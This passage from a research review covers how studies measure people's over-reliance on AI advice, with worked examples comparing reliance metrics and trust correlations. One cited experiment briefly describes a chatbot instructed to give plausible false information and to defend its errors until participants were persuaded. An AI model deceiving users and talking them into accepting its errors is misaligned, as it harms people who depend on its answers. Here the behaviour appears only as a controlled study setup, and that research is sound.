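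For writing tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, usually divided by the length of the text. If a person changes 20 words of a chatbot's 200-word letter, the edit distance is about 10%. Every changed word counts equally, so changing "safe" to "unsafe" barely affects the result. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest comparing the meaning of individual sentences and paragraphs, and tracking how much of the AI's output people adopt over a conversation.

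Whether people copy a chatbot's reply matters because they can ask for the same help and use it differently. *RelianceScope* (2026), a framework for studying students who use chatbots, separates how students seek help from what they do with the reply. Two students might both ask for a complete program, but one might study it while the other pastes it into her assignment.

Delegation involves more reliance than taking advice, because the AI carries out the task itself. Researchers can record whether people hand over a task, how much of it they hand over, and whether they check the result. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants were more likely to refuse an AI's help when it would act for them than when it would only advise them on the same task. Researchers who measure only how people use advice may therefore overestimate people's willingness to delegate.

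### Interaction patterns linked to over-reliance

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether clicks, scrolling and typing could reveal over-reliance while people worked. They had 77 people from two universities do three tasks with a GPT-4 chatbot that they had instructed to give plausible false information:

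- In a quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. Their over-reliance score was how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it.
- They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The score was the share of 11 planted errors that ended up in their summaries.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The score was the share of 20 planted errors that ended up in their plans.

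A browser extension recorded what participants did. Liu and colleagues divided the recordings into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They then compared the groups with the over-reliance scores and described five patterns:

- **Copying.** When planning the trip, people with high over-reliance pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing it. Those with low over-reliance pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
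- **Reading the task first.** In the summary and trip tasks, some people with low over-reliance began by scrolling through the instructions or the article. This pattern never appeared in groups with high over-reliance.
- **Returning to the chatbot.** In the quiz, people with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot's answer each time they ranked an item. Those with low over-reliance read it and then did the ranking themselves.
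- **Editing.** In the summary task, people with high over-reliance moved quickly to prominent parts of the page and copied or pasted long blocks of text. Those with low over-reliance made small changes at precise points.
- **Hesitating.** In the quiz, nine people with high over-reliance paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chatbot's window. Some had doubts and questioned the chatbot, but accepted its answer in the end.

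The hesitating pattern is further evidence that follow-up questions do not reliably indicate caution. Liu and colleagues had told the chatbot to defend its errors, and one participant reported that the chatbot "convinced me" after a disagreement.

It is unclear how well these patterns would identify over-reliance in new users. The software found 154 groups of similar segments, and 54 of them passed checks on data the researchers had set aside. Only 18 of the 54 had clearly high or low over-reliance scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

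The link between copying and over-reliance also comes partly from the scoring. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs of a travel plan will usually carry over more planted errors than someone who pastes single sentences, even if both check equally little. Participants had 15 minutes for each task and were told to use the chatbot, so some may have copied because they were in a hurry. Since four of the five patterns appeared in only one task each, a warning system based on them might not work for other tasks.

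### Self-reported reliance and dependency

Some researchers ask people how they use AI instead of observing them. This is easier with essays and other work that has no single correct answer. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, describes a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues (2025) that people complete after solving a problem with generative AI. An exploratory factor analysis of 800 responses produced four factors, which the researchers then tested on another 730 responses and on 1,173 from a second activity. The items were fairly consistent (alpha = 0.84). Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, describe three of the factors. Reflective use includes revising prompts and reading replies critically, cautious use means noticing AI errors and reacting to them, and thoughtless use includes adopting replies without major changes. The fourth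 factor is collaborative use.

These are different ways of relying on AI, so a student can score high on more than one. Hossain and Nawmi note that Hou and colleagues tested the scale on undergraduates at a single Asian university. They developed their own 20-item scale for academic writing with 382 undergraduates at a US university, and interviewed 14 of them. Their scale distinguishes, for example, students who check AI text from those who let AI do most of the writing.

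The Generative AI Dependency Scale measures dependency, which is different from over-reliance. Verí reports that Goh and colleagues (2025) tested the scale in six studies with 1,333 people and found three factors: preoccupation with AI, negative consequences of using it, and withdrawal. The scale's internal consistency was high (alpha of 0.92 to 0.93), and people who took it twice got similar scores. Higher scores were associated with worse task performance and weaker critical thinking. A person who uses a chatbot once and follows its wrong advice about a medicine has over-relied on it without being dependent, while a dependent user may still check every answer.

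Neither scale can replace observation, because people may not know how they behave. A student who misses most of a chatbot's errors cannot report having accepted them, and could honestly give herself a high score for cautious use. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 92% of the cases where they later said they had noticed no problem.

Research on AI literacy, meaning knowledge and skill in using AI, gives another reason to doubt self-reports. Verí combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores, and found an average correlation of only 0.055. All three came from one research programme and none measured reliance, so the result may not apply to reliance scales. Self-reports can sometimes predict behaviour, though. Verí describes a questionnaire about critical thinking in which higher scorers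 were better at judging whether claims were true in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based chatbot. Researchers could test a reliance scale similarly by checking whether students who report cautious use correct more planted errors.

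## Separating over-reliance from appropriate reliance

In a judge-advisor experiment, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Researchers disagree about which of the eight count as over-reliance.

### Three ways to label the eight combinations

The traditional approach applies the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, so it considers only the advice and the final answer.

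Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also take the first answer into account. They label only the four combinations in which only the person or only the AI was right at first. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, ask whether the AI had a good or bad influence, and label all eight combinations. The table below follows a comparison by Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Its last column gives the counts for an example described after the table.

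| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 |
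| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance | 50 |

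The term "beneficial over-reliance" is confusing because it means switching from a wrong answer to correct advice, which is not over-reliance under the other two approaches.

Schemmer and colleagues left out the four combinations in which the person and the AI agree at first, partly because that agreement may be coincidental. Also, if the person then chooses something else, it is doubtful that the final answer reflects reliance on either their own judgment or the AI. They add that it matters ethically whether bad AI advice led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. For example, a doctor might miss a cancer because of the advice, or might have missed it without the advice.

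### A worked example

Suppose a pharmacy student answers 100 yes-or-no questions about drug interactions, then sees a chatbot's answers and can change her own. At first, both are right on 50 questions, only the student is right on 10, only the chatbot is right on 30, and both are wrong on 10. So the student starts with 60 right answers and the chatbot has 80.

She switches to the chatbot's answer on 24 of the 30 questions where only the chatbot is right. On the 10 where only she is right, she keeps her answer on 4 and switches on 6. She never changes an answer that the chatbot agrees with. She ends with 50 + 24 + 4 = 78 right answers.

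The traditional measures are:

over-reliance = wrong advice in the final answers / all wrong advice = (10 + 6) / 20 = 80%

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice = 6 / 80 = 7.5%

Schemmer and colleagues instead calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to match right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice = 24 / 30 = 0.8

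RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice = 4 / 10 = 0.4

Now suppose that two classmates start with the same answers as the student. One always follows the chatbot, and the other ignores it completely.

| Measure | Student | Always follows | Always ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 78 | 80 | 60 |
| Agreement fraction | 90% | 100% | 60% |
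| Switch fraction | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Traditional over-reliance | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Traditional under-reliance | 7.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| RAIR | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| RSR | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The classmate who ignores the chatbot still gets an over-reliance score of 50%, because he and the chatbot happened to make the same mistake on 10 questions and the traditional measure counts each of these as over-reliance. Ten of the student's 16 cases are also shared mistakes, so the chatbot's advice led her to a wrong answer in only six.

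The classmate who always follows the chatbot gets the most questions right, even though he has the highest possible over-reliance score and the lowest possible RSR because he accepted every wrong answer it gave. Advising him to follow the chatbot less often would be misleading unless he could tell when to do so. The student followed it less often. She kept four right answers of her own that he gave up, but rejected six right answers from the chatbot that he accepted, so she finished two behind him.

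*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that when an AI is much more accurate than people, following it blindly is likely to work about as well as checking its answers. This makes it hard for researchers to tell from accuracy alone whether people understand the advice or simply accept it.

When most of the AI's advice is right, a score that combines all the questions can also rise just because people follow the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it and got the right answer about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

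### Reading RAIR and RSR together

A high RSR can reflect a reluctance to change one's mind rather than skill at spotting wrong advice. This probably happened in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's advice. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

Among participants who saw the advice without an explanation, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. This means that participants switched to the advice 30% of the time when their own answer was wrong and the advice was right, and 28% of the time when their own answer was right and the advice was wrong. These similar rates give little sign that participants could tell good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people were largely able to recognise wrong advice.

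A simple check for this is RAIR + RSR − 1, which equals the rate of switching to right advice minus the rate of switching to wrong advice. It is 0 for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong and 1 for someone who always can. The hotel-review participants scored 0.01 without explanations and 0.08 with them. The pharmacy student scores 0.2. Both of her classmates score 0, since one always switches and the other never does.

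The same calculation helps interpret the results of *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions with an AI's help. Their average RAIR was 10% and their average RSR was 86%. They therefore gave up about 14% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, compared with 10% of their wrong answers when it was right. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but these figures are no evidence that the dermatologists could recognise wrong advice.

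Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely appropriately on AI when their final answers are more accurate than both their own first answers and the AI's. They do not treat any particular RAIR or RSR as appropriate. The hotel-review participants did not meet this accuracy standard. Neither does the student, who gets 78 answers right to the chatbot's 80, nor the classmate, who always follows the chatbot and so can only equal it.

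### Beneficial and detrimental influence

Cabitza and colleagues compare good and bad influence with odds ratios. The measure they call automation bias concerns right answers that meet wrong advice. If a person gives up *d* of these answers and keeps *b* of them, out of *N* questions in total, then

automation bias = [*d* / (*N* − *d*)] × [(*N* − *b*) / *b*]

For the student, this is (6 / 94) × (96 / 4), or about 1.5. A value above 1 means that wrong advice misled her more often than she resisted it. A second measure applies the same formula to cases where her answer was wrong and the advice was right, with *d* as the number of wrong answers she kept and *b* as the number she gave up. Her result is (6 / 94) × (76 / 24), or about 0.2, so she usually accepted right advice when she needed it. Casolin and colleagues call the second measure detrimental algorithmic aversion, while Campagner, Fregosi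 and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, call it self-anchoring bias.

Campagner and colleagues prefer automation bias to RSR partly because it uses all the questions, which they expect to make the estimate more precise. The gain seems small, because the student's score depends almost entirely on the 10 questions where only she was right at first. If she had kept five of those answers instead of four, her score would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.0. They also write that automation bias is 1 when RSR is 0, but a person with an RSR of 0 has kept no right answers, so their formula would divide by zero. A score of 1 corresponds to an RSR of 0.5.

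The two odds ratios can still show differences in reliance that the agreement rate doesn't. Campagner and colleagues compared four studies of clinicians who gave a diagnosis before and after seeing AI advice. In one, 12 radiologists looked for injuries in 120 knee scans, and their final diagnoses matched the AI's 71% of the time. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for fractures in 12 spine X-rays, and their final diagnoses matched the AI's 72% of the time. But self-anchoring bias was 6.94 for the radiologists and 0.20 for the orthopaedists. When the AI was right and their first diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists usually kept their own diagnosis, while the orthopaedists usually accepted the AI's. The X-ray study included only 84 decisions, so its figures are rough.

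Campagner and colleagues also use the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out, by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. If a doctor and an AI agree on a correct diagnosis and the doctor becomes more confident, this counts towards appropriate reliance. So does becoming less confident when both are wrong. This is sensible because advice can affect people without changing their answers. But a doctor who starts at the top of the confidence scale can't become more confident, and so gets no credit when the AI confirms a correct diagnosis.

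### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

The student did worse than the chatbot alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more. Yet by the traditional measures, her main fault was over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues note this kind of contradiction in published experiments and argue that the usual definition fails to separate following an AI too often or too rarely overall from following it in the wrong cases.

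To separate the two, they treat each disagreement as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. How often the person chooses the AI's answer is the reliance level, which is the same as the switch fraction. They then compare four scores:

1. The baseline is the better of two simple strategies, always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer.
2. The benchmark is the best score that a perfectly rational person could expect from choosing case by case, using all the information available.
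3. The restricted benchmark is the best score that this rational person could expect with the participant's reliance level.
4. The last score is the one the participant actually got.

The two losses are:

reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

For the pharmacy questions, the baseline is 80, the score from always following the chatbot. Someone who knew who was right in every disagreement would score 90, missing only the 10 questions that the student and the chatbot both got wrong. That person would choose the chatbot's answer in 30 of the 40 disagreements. The student also chose it 30 times, so her reliance loss is 0. Her discrimination loss is (90 − 78) / 10 = 1.2, because she followed the chatbot in some of the wrong cases. The classmate who always follows it has a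 reliance loss of (90 − 80) / 10 = 1 and a discrimination loss of 0.

However, nobody taking the test could know who was right every time. Suppose instead that nothing distinguishes one disagreement from another. The chatbot is right in three-quarters of them, so the rational choice is to follow it every time and expect 80 right answers. Someone who followed it in 30 disagreements chosen at random would expect only 75. By this standard the student under-relied, and her three extra right answers were luck. (The benchmark and the baseline are now both 80, so the formulas divide by zero, and a researcher would have to report the loss in questions instead.)

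The student's result therefore depends on how much she could have known, which is hard to estimate. If every case in an experiment is different, a benchmark calculated from the results in effect uses the right answers in hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat that benchmark as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and check those choices on data they set aside.

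Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave people questions from the US law-school admission test and advice from an AI of similar accuracy. People did better with the AI than either did alone, but explanations did not help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so a warning to trust the AI less would have done little good.

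They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition they examined. Even a rational person who considered the participants' own answers as well as the AI's would have done little better than by following the AI alone. An experiment like this can show how often people accept the AI's advice, but it gives them little chance to improve on that advice.

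Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. This objection applies only when researchers report the reliance level alone, because the discrimination loss takes such rejections into account. The reliance level is a rate, so it does not show which advice a person rejected.

### Judging the result or the choice

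*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Outcome grading depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, while strategy grading depends on whether following it was a good choice given what the person could have known.

Suppose the student did part of her training on a heart ward, and 10 of the 40 disagreements concern heart medicines. She is right on six of these and the chatbot on four. On the other 30, she is right on four and the chatbot on 26. If she knows roughly how good each of them is on each topic, she does best by keeping her own answers about heart medicines and following the chatbot on everything else. This gives her 50 + 6 + 26 = 82 right answers, two more than the chatbot alone.

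Her RAIR would be 0.87 and her RSR 0.6. Judged by outcome, she under-relied four times and over-relied four times, but her strategy was not mistaken, since she had no way of identifying those eight cases. A target of 1 for both measures would be unrealistic for her. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people will probably never reach it in practice, partly because some AI errors are random.

Whether reliance is appropriate also depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. Casolin and colleagues describe a theory that people weigh this effort against the risk of accepting a mistake. Looking up all 40 disagreements in a reference book might take the student two hours and give her at most 10 more right answers than always following the chatbot. That would be excessive for a practice quiz but reasonable if each question were about a real patient.

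*In Search of Verifiability* gives another reason to be wary of outcome grading, because it shows that people with similar reliance scores can differ widely in accuracy. In the paper's example, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI's help, and both can tell perfectly when the AI is right. Both therefore show near-perfect reliance under outcome grading, but Avery can expect to get 82% of the images right and Blake only 55%. The difference must come from the images that the AI gets wrong, which they have to classify themselves. With so many categories, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, and this still counts as appropriate reliance. The paper recommends strategy grading, or dropping the term "appropriate reliance" and measuring overall performance.

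Some definitions judge both a person's strategy and its result. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is more accurate than people, which is a sensible strategy, and ideally only when it is right, which would be a perfect result.

Outcome grading is better for measuring harm. A dangerous drug combination can hurt a patient even if the pharmacist had good reasons to believe the chatbot. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system needs to know how many wrong recommendations its staff would accept, including those that no reasonable person would have caught. Strategy grading is fairer to the staff and shows whether better training could have prevented the mistakes.

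### Calibrated trust is not enough

Calibrated trust matches a system's performance, but appropriate reliance also requires a person to decide whether to rely on each answer. A student may correctly believe that a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions without knowing which 20 it gets wrong.

Acting on such a belief in the obvious way can even be a mistake. Suppose she reasons that if a source is right 80% of the time, she should follow it in 80% of their disagreements, and she picks those at random. She can expect 50 + 24 + 2 = 76 right answers. A classmate who wrongly thinks that the chatbot never makes mistakes will always follow it and get 80 right, which is better than her score even though his trust is badly calibrated and hers is perfectly calibrated.

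Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it on seven, so that her rate of following matches the AI's accuracy. If she follows the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten of her decisions are right. If she follows all three wrong recommendations and only four of the right ones, she gets four right.

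The right amount of reliance also depends on the user's own ability. Suppose an experienced pharmacist gets 95 of the 100 questions right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's. She and the chatbot will disagree on about 23 questions, and she will be right on 19 of them. She and the student should trust the chatbot equally, since it is equally accurate for both. But if neither can tell when the chatbot is right in a disagreement, the student should always accept its answer and the pharmacist should always keep her own.

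Trust is a better guide when it is what Lee and See call specific, meaning that it attaches to particular functions. A student who trusts the chatbot on antibiotics but not on heart medicines can use that difference to decide when to follow its advice. She could still misjudge individual cases or be too rushed to act on what she knows.

### How 22 studies measured appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed which of these measures researchers use. They searched the Scopus and ACM Digital Library databases for work published since 2018 and got 729 results. They kept only full, peer-reviewed papers about experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. The experiments also had to measure appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance through behaviour. Twenty-two papers qualified, most published between 2023 and 2025.

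Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional approach, ten used that of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used that of Cabitza and colleagues. Most reported several measures:

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

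The last measure, which *Knowing About Knowing* also uses, is the share of correct final answers among questions where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The student scores 70% (28 out of 40), and the classmate who always follows the chatbot scores 75%.

These counts do not show how common each measure is in research on AI advice generally, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. The excluded studies may well outnumber the included ones. Their sample also provides little evidence about experts, because 20 of the 22 studies recruited people without special knowledge of the task. In seven studies, the researchers only simulated the AI.

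Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers need common measures to compare their results, but their own review defines over-reliance in two ways. The main text defines it as accepting incorrect advice, which gives 80% for the student if shared mistakes count. The formula in the appendix divides the number of right answers that people gave up because of the advice by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 6 / 40, or 15%, for the same student. Someone who compared an 80% from one study with a 15% from another might conclude that one chatbot was far more misleading, when only the formulas differed.

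Agreeing on a single measure would not solve this, because each one leaves something out. RAIR and RSR ignore the AI's effect on people who already agree with it, and accuracy does not show how people reached their answers. It would be more useful if every study published how many times each of the eight combinations occurred, as in the last column of the first table. Readers could then calculate all of these measures themselves, except the few that need more information, such as Campagner and colleagues' confidence ratings or Guo and colleagues' benchmark.

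### Questions with no agreed right answer

All of these measures require a right answer, and many questions that people ask chatbots do not have one, such as whether to take a job in another city or how to word an apology. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly studied tasks with fixed answers. They call for new measures for generative AI, whose outputs can be right in some respects and wrong in others, or more useful to one person than to another.

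Researchers can score only the parts of the advice that can be right or wrong. Advice about a job may include claims about rent, tax or notice periods, and a researcher can check whether the user accepted a false one. Researchers can also use the user's own requirements as a standard, as in Zheng and colleagues' smart-lock experiment. This works for practical choices, but it leaves out the judgement that often matters most, such as whether a higher salary is worth living far from one's family.

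Researchers can also define over-reliance by how people reach a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who accepts flattering or biased advice about a relationship or career without critically evaluating it. By this definition, a person can over-rely on advice that turns out well. Critical evaluation is hard to observe, though, because a user who thinks hard about the advice and agrees with it may send the same short reply as one who barely reads it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

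Researchers can measure the influence of advice without deciding which advice is right if they randomly assign people to receive opposite advice. Suppose 200 people read about the same job offer. A chatbot advises half of them to accept it and the other half to refuse, and 70% of the first group accept compared with 40% of the second. The difference in advice has then changed the acceptance rate by 30 percentage points. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even though the AI was inconsistent.

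A large difference is worrying if the chatbot's recommendation depends on something irrelevant, such as how the user happened to phrase the question. But it doesn't show that any particular person relied too much. Someone who thinks both options are equally good may reasonably let a chatbot decide, as they might toss a coin. The researcher could identify these people by asking everyone, before the advice, how strongly they prefer one option. If people with a strong preference changed their minds as often as those with none, and couldn't say why, that would be better evidence of over-reliance.

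## How closely reliance follows trust and perceived legitimacy

Most of the correlations between trust in a language model and reliance on it are positive but modest, so how much a particular person relies on a model is a poor guide to how much they trust it. There is hardly any evidence on whether people who rely more on a model also see its use as more legitimate. If a company finds that people follow its chatbot's advice four times out of five, it therefore has only weak grounds to conclude that they trust the chatbot, and hardly any to conclude that they consider it a proper source of advice.

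### Four explanations of a correlation

Suppose researchers find that people who trust a chatbot more also rely on it more. This could happen for at least four reasons:

- Trust leads to reliance. The woman with two medicines takes both because she believes the chatbot's answer. She may also follow its advice because she regards it as a proper source.
- Reliance leads to trust. She takes both medicines because the pharmacy is shut, comes to no harm, and trusts the chatbot more the next time. After a year of asking it about medicines, doing so may also seem normal to her.
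- Something else raises both. If a chatbot is accurate or writes fluently, people may rate it as trustworthy and legitimate, and may also find its advice easier to act on.
- The trust questionnaire asks about reliance. If one of its statements is "I would follow this chatbot's advice", people who intend to follow the advice get higher trust scores, whatever their reasons.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, traces the second explanation to a 1989 paper by Thomas Sheridan, who suggested that people come to trust automation because they want to trust the things they depend on.

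In any of the first three cases, the company could infer something about trust from reliance, because that only requires the two to be correlated. The inference fails when reliance changes for a new reason. Suppose the company makes its chatbot free and people use it twice as much. If trust leads to reliance, nothing has happened to raise trust. If reliance leads to trust, trust should rise later, provided the advice is good. If accuracy had raised both, trust should stay the same, because the chatbot's accuracy hasn't changed. In the fourth case, the original correlation may only have shown that people who say they will follow advice tend to follow it.

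### Correlations in automation research

The largest body of evidence comes from older kinds of automation, such as alarms and decision aids. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that measured both trust and dependence, its term for what this report calls reliance. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more.

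A similar review in Patton's dissertation lists 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they used the automation or agreed with it. The average was 0.15. At that level, only about 55 of every 100 people who rely on a system more than average also trust it more than average.

The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the extremes mean little. The 0.71 comes from a study of six people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 1. The five correlations from the largest samples (120 to 360 people) lay between 0.09 and 0.44. Patton notes that one study reported a statistically significant correlation but left out the figure for a non-significant one, which may have made the average slightly too high.

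Trust was more closely linked to checking. In three eye-tracking studies, people with more trust in the automation spent less time monitoring it, with an average correlation of −0.31. This fits Nguyen's account of trust as an attitude of not questioning. It also suggests that whether people check an answer might be a better behavioural sign of trust than whether they accept it.

These correlations compare people with one another. Researchers can also change the automation and see whether trust and reliance change with it. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. The exact ratio depends on how one compares a rating with a rate of use, but a company that improves its chatbot and sees trust ratings climb could easily overestimate how much more people will rely on it.

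The reliability experiments also support the third explanation, because changing the system affected both trust and reliance. Some experimenters used mediation analysis to argue that reliability increases reliance by increasing trust. Patton is cautious about this claim. As with the disclosure experiments, mediation analysis alone cannot establish causation.

### Trust and following AI health advice

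*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports a more recent experiment in which 385 people in the UK each read about a real patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from OpenAI's o3 language model, chose again, and completed several questionnaires. The researchers counted people as relying on the advice if they switched to it, which was possible only for the 146 who had at first disagreed with o3.

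| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching to the advice |
|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | 0.35 |
| TAIGHA distrust items | −0.19 |
| TIAS | 0.24 |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 |

With 146 people, the true correlation for the trust items could plausibly be between 0.20 and 0.49. General trust in technology was almost unrelated to switching, so surveying people about how they feel about technology is a poor way to predict whether they will follow a particular piece of advice.

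TAIGHA's developers think it predicted switching better than the TIAS because it measures trust in specific advice, while the TIAS measures how trustworthy a system seems. But two of TAIGHA's five trust items are "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" and "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and someone who has just switched to the advice will probably agree with both. The developers deliberately chose items close to behaviour, which makes sense for a scale meant to predict what people do but is a drawback for testing whether an attitude and a behaviour go together. The gap between 0.35 and 0.24 could also be due to chance in a sample of this size.

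The developers could test for overlap by correlating each of the five items separately with switching. If the two items about following and relying correlated much more strongly with switching than the item "The AI provides advice that should lead to better health" did, overlap would be the likely reason for TAIGHA's advantage.

Participants rated their trust after making their final choice, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify it. They also saw different cases, and o3 may have been more convincing on some than on others, which would have raised both trust and switching in those cases. The correlation of 0.35 is therefore compatible with all four explanations.

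Distrust had a weaker link with switching than trust did, possibly because it can be sensible to follow advice even when you distrust it. A person who distrusts a chatbot may still go to hospital when it recommends emergency care, because an unnecessary trip does less harm than an untreated heart attack.

### A fact-checking experiment with contradictory figures

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each evaluated an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two evidence documents, and then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Afterwards they completed a ten-item trust questionnaire. Across all participants, those with higher trust scores tended to use the verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.425).

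However, participants were in three groups that saw different kinds of explanation, and the reported correlations within the groups were −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. An overall correlation can be positive while every group's correlation is negative, but only if the groups differ greatly, for example if one has much higher trust and reliance than another. These groups were nearly the same. Their average trust scores ranged from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used the AI's verdict between 52% and 58% of the time. Going by the reported tests, differences between the groups can have added only about 0.01 to the overall correlation.

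If the group figures are right, the overall correlation should be about −0.3. If only their signs are wrong, it should be positive but no higher than about 0.36. The reported correlation of 0.425 fits neither case, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

The other results make a positive correlation more plausible. Participants who trusted the AI more reported using its explanations more often (0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, Sun (2026) reports that participants accepted the AI's verdict in 50% of the cases where they used the evidence and 64% of the cases where they did not. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who trusted the system less probably checked more and accepted its verdict less often,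 but the size of the correlation remains uncertain.

The thesis also renames the scale from "trust", the term Warren and colleagues had used, to "subjective reliance", because Sun and the other researchers came to see the questionnaire as essentially a measure of that. Four of the ten items, including "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims", concern relying on the system or using what it provides. The other six concern its competence, honesty and good intentions. The health-advice scale in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* comes from the same earlier research and has a similar item, "I can always rely on them in a tough health situation".

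A few such items can make a large difference. Suppose a questionnaire has two equal parts, one about beliefs and one about intentions to rely on the system. The belief score correlates at 0.2 with behaviour and the intention score at 0.5, and the two scores correlate at 0.6 with each other. Their average then correlates with behaviour at

(0.2 + 0.5) / √(2 + 2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that trust was moderately linked to reliance, although beliefs about the system were weakly linked to it. Reporting the two scores separately would avoid this error.

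### Trust from one question to the next

A person's trust in a chatbot can change within minutes. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether people rely on an AI more at moments when they trust it more. Each participant answered 30 questions with advice from a simulated AI (a judge-advisor design). After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next question.

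The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95 in three groups: 30 people answering science questions with an AI that stated its confidence accurately, 30 answering them with an overconfident AI, and 20 doctors making diagnoses.

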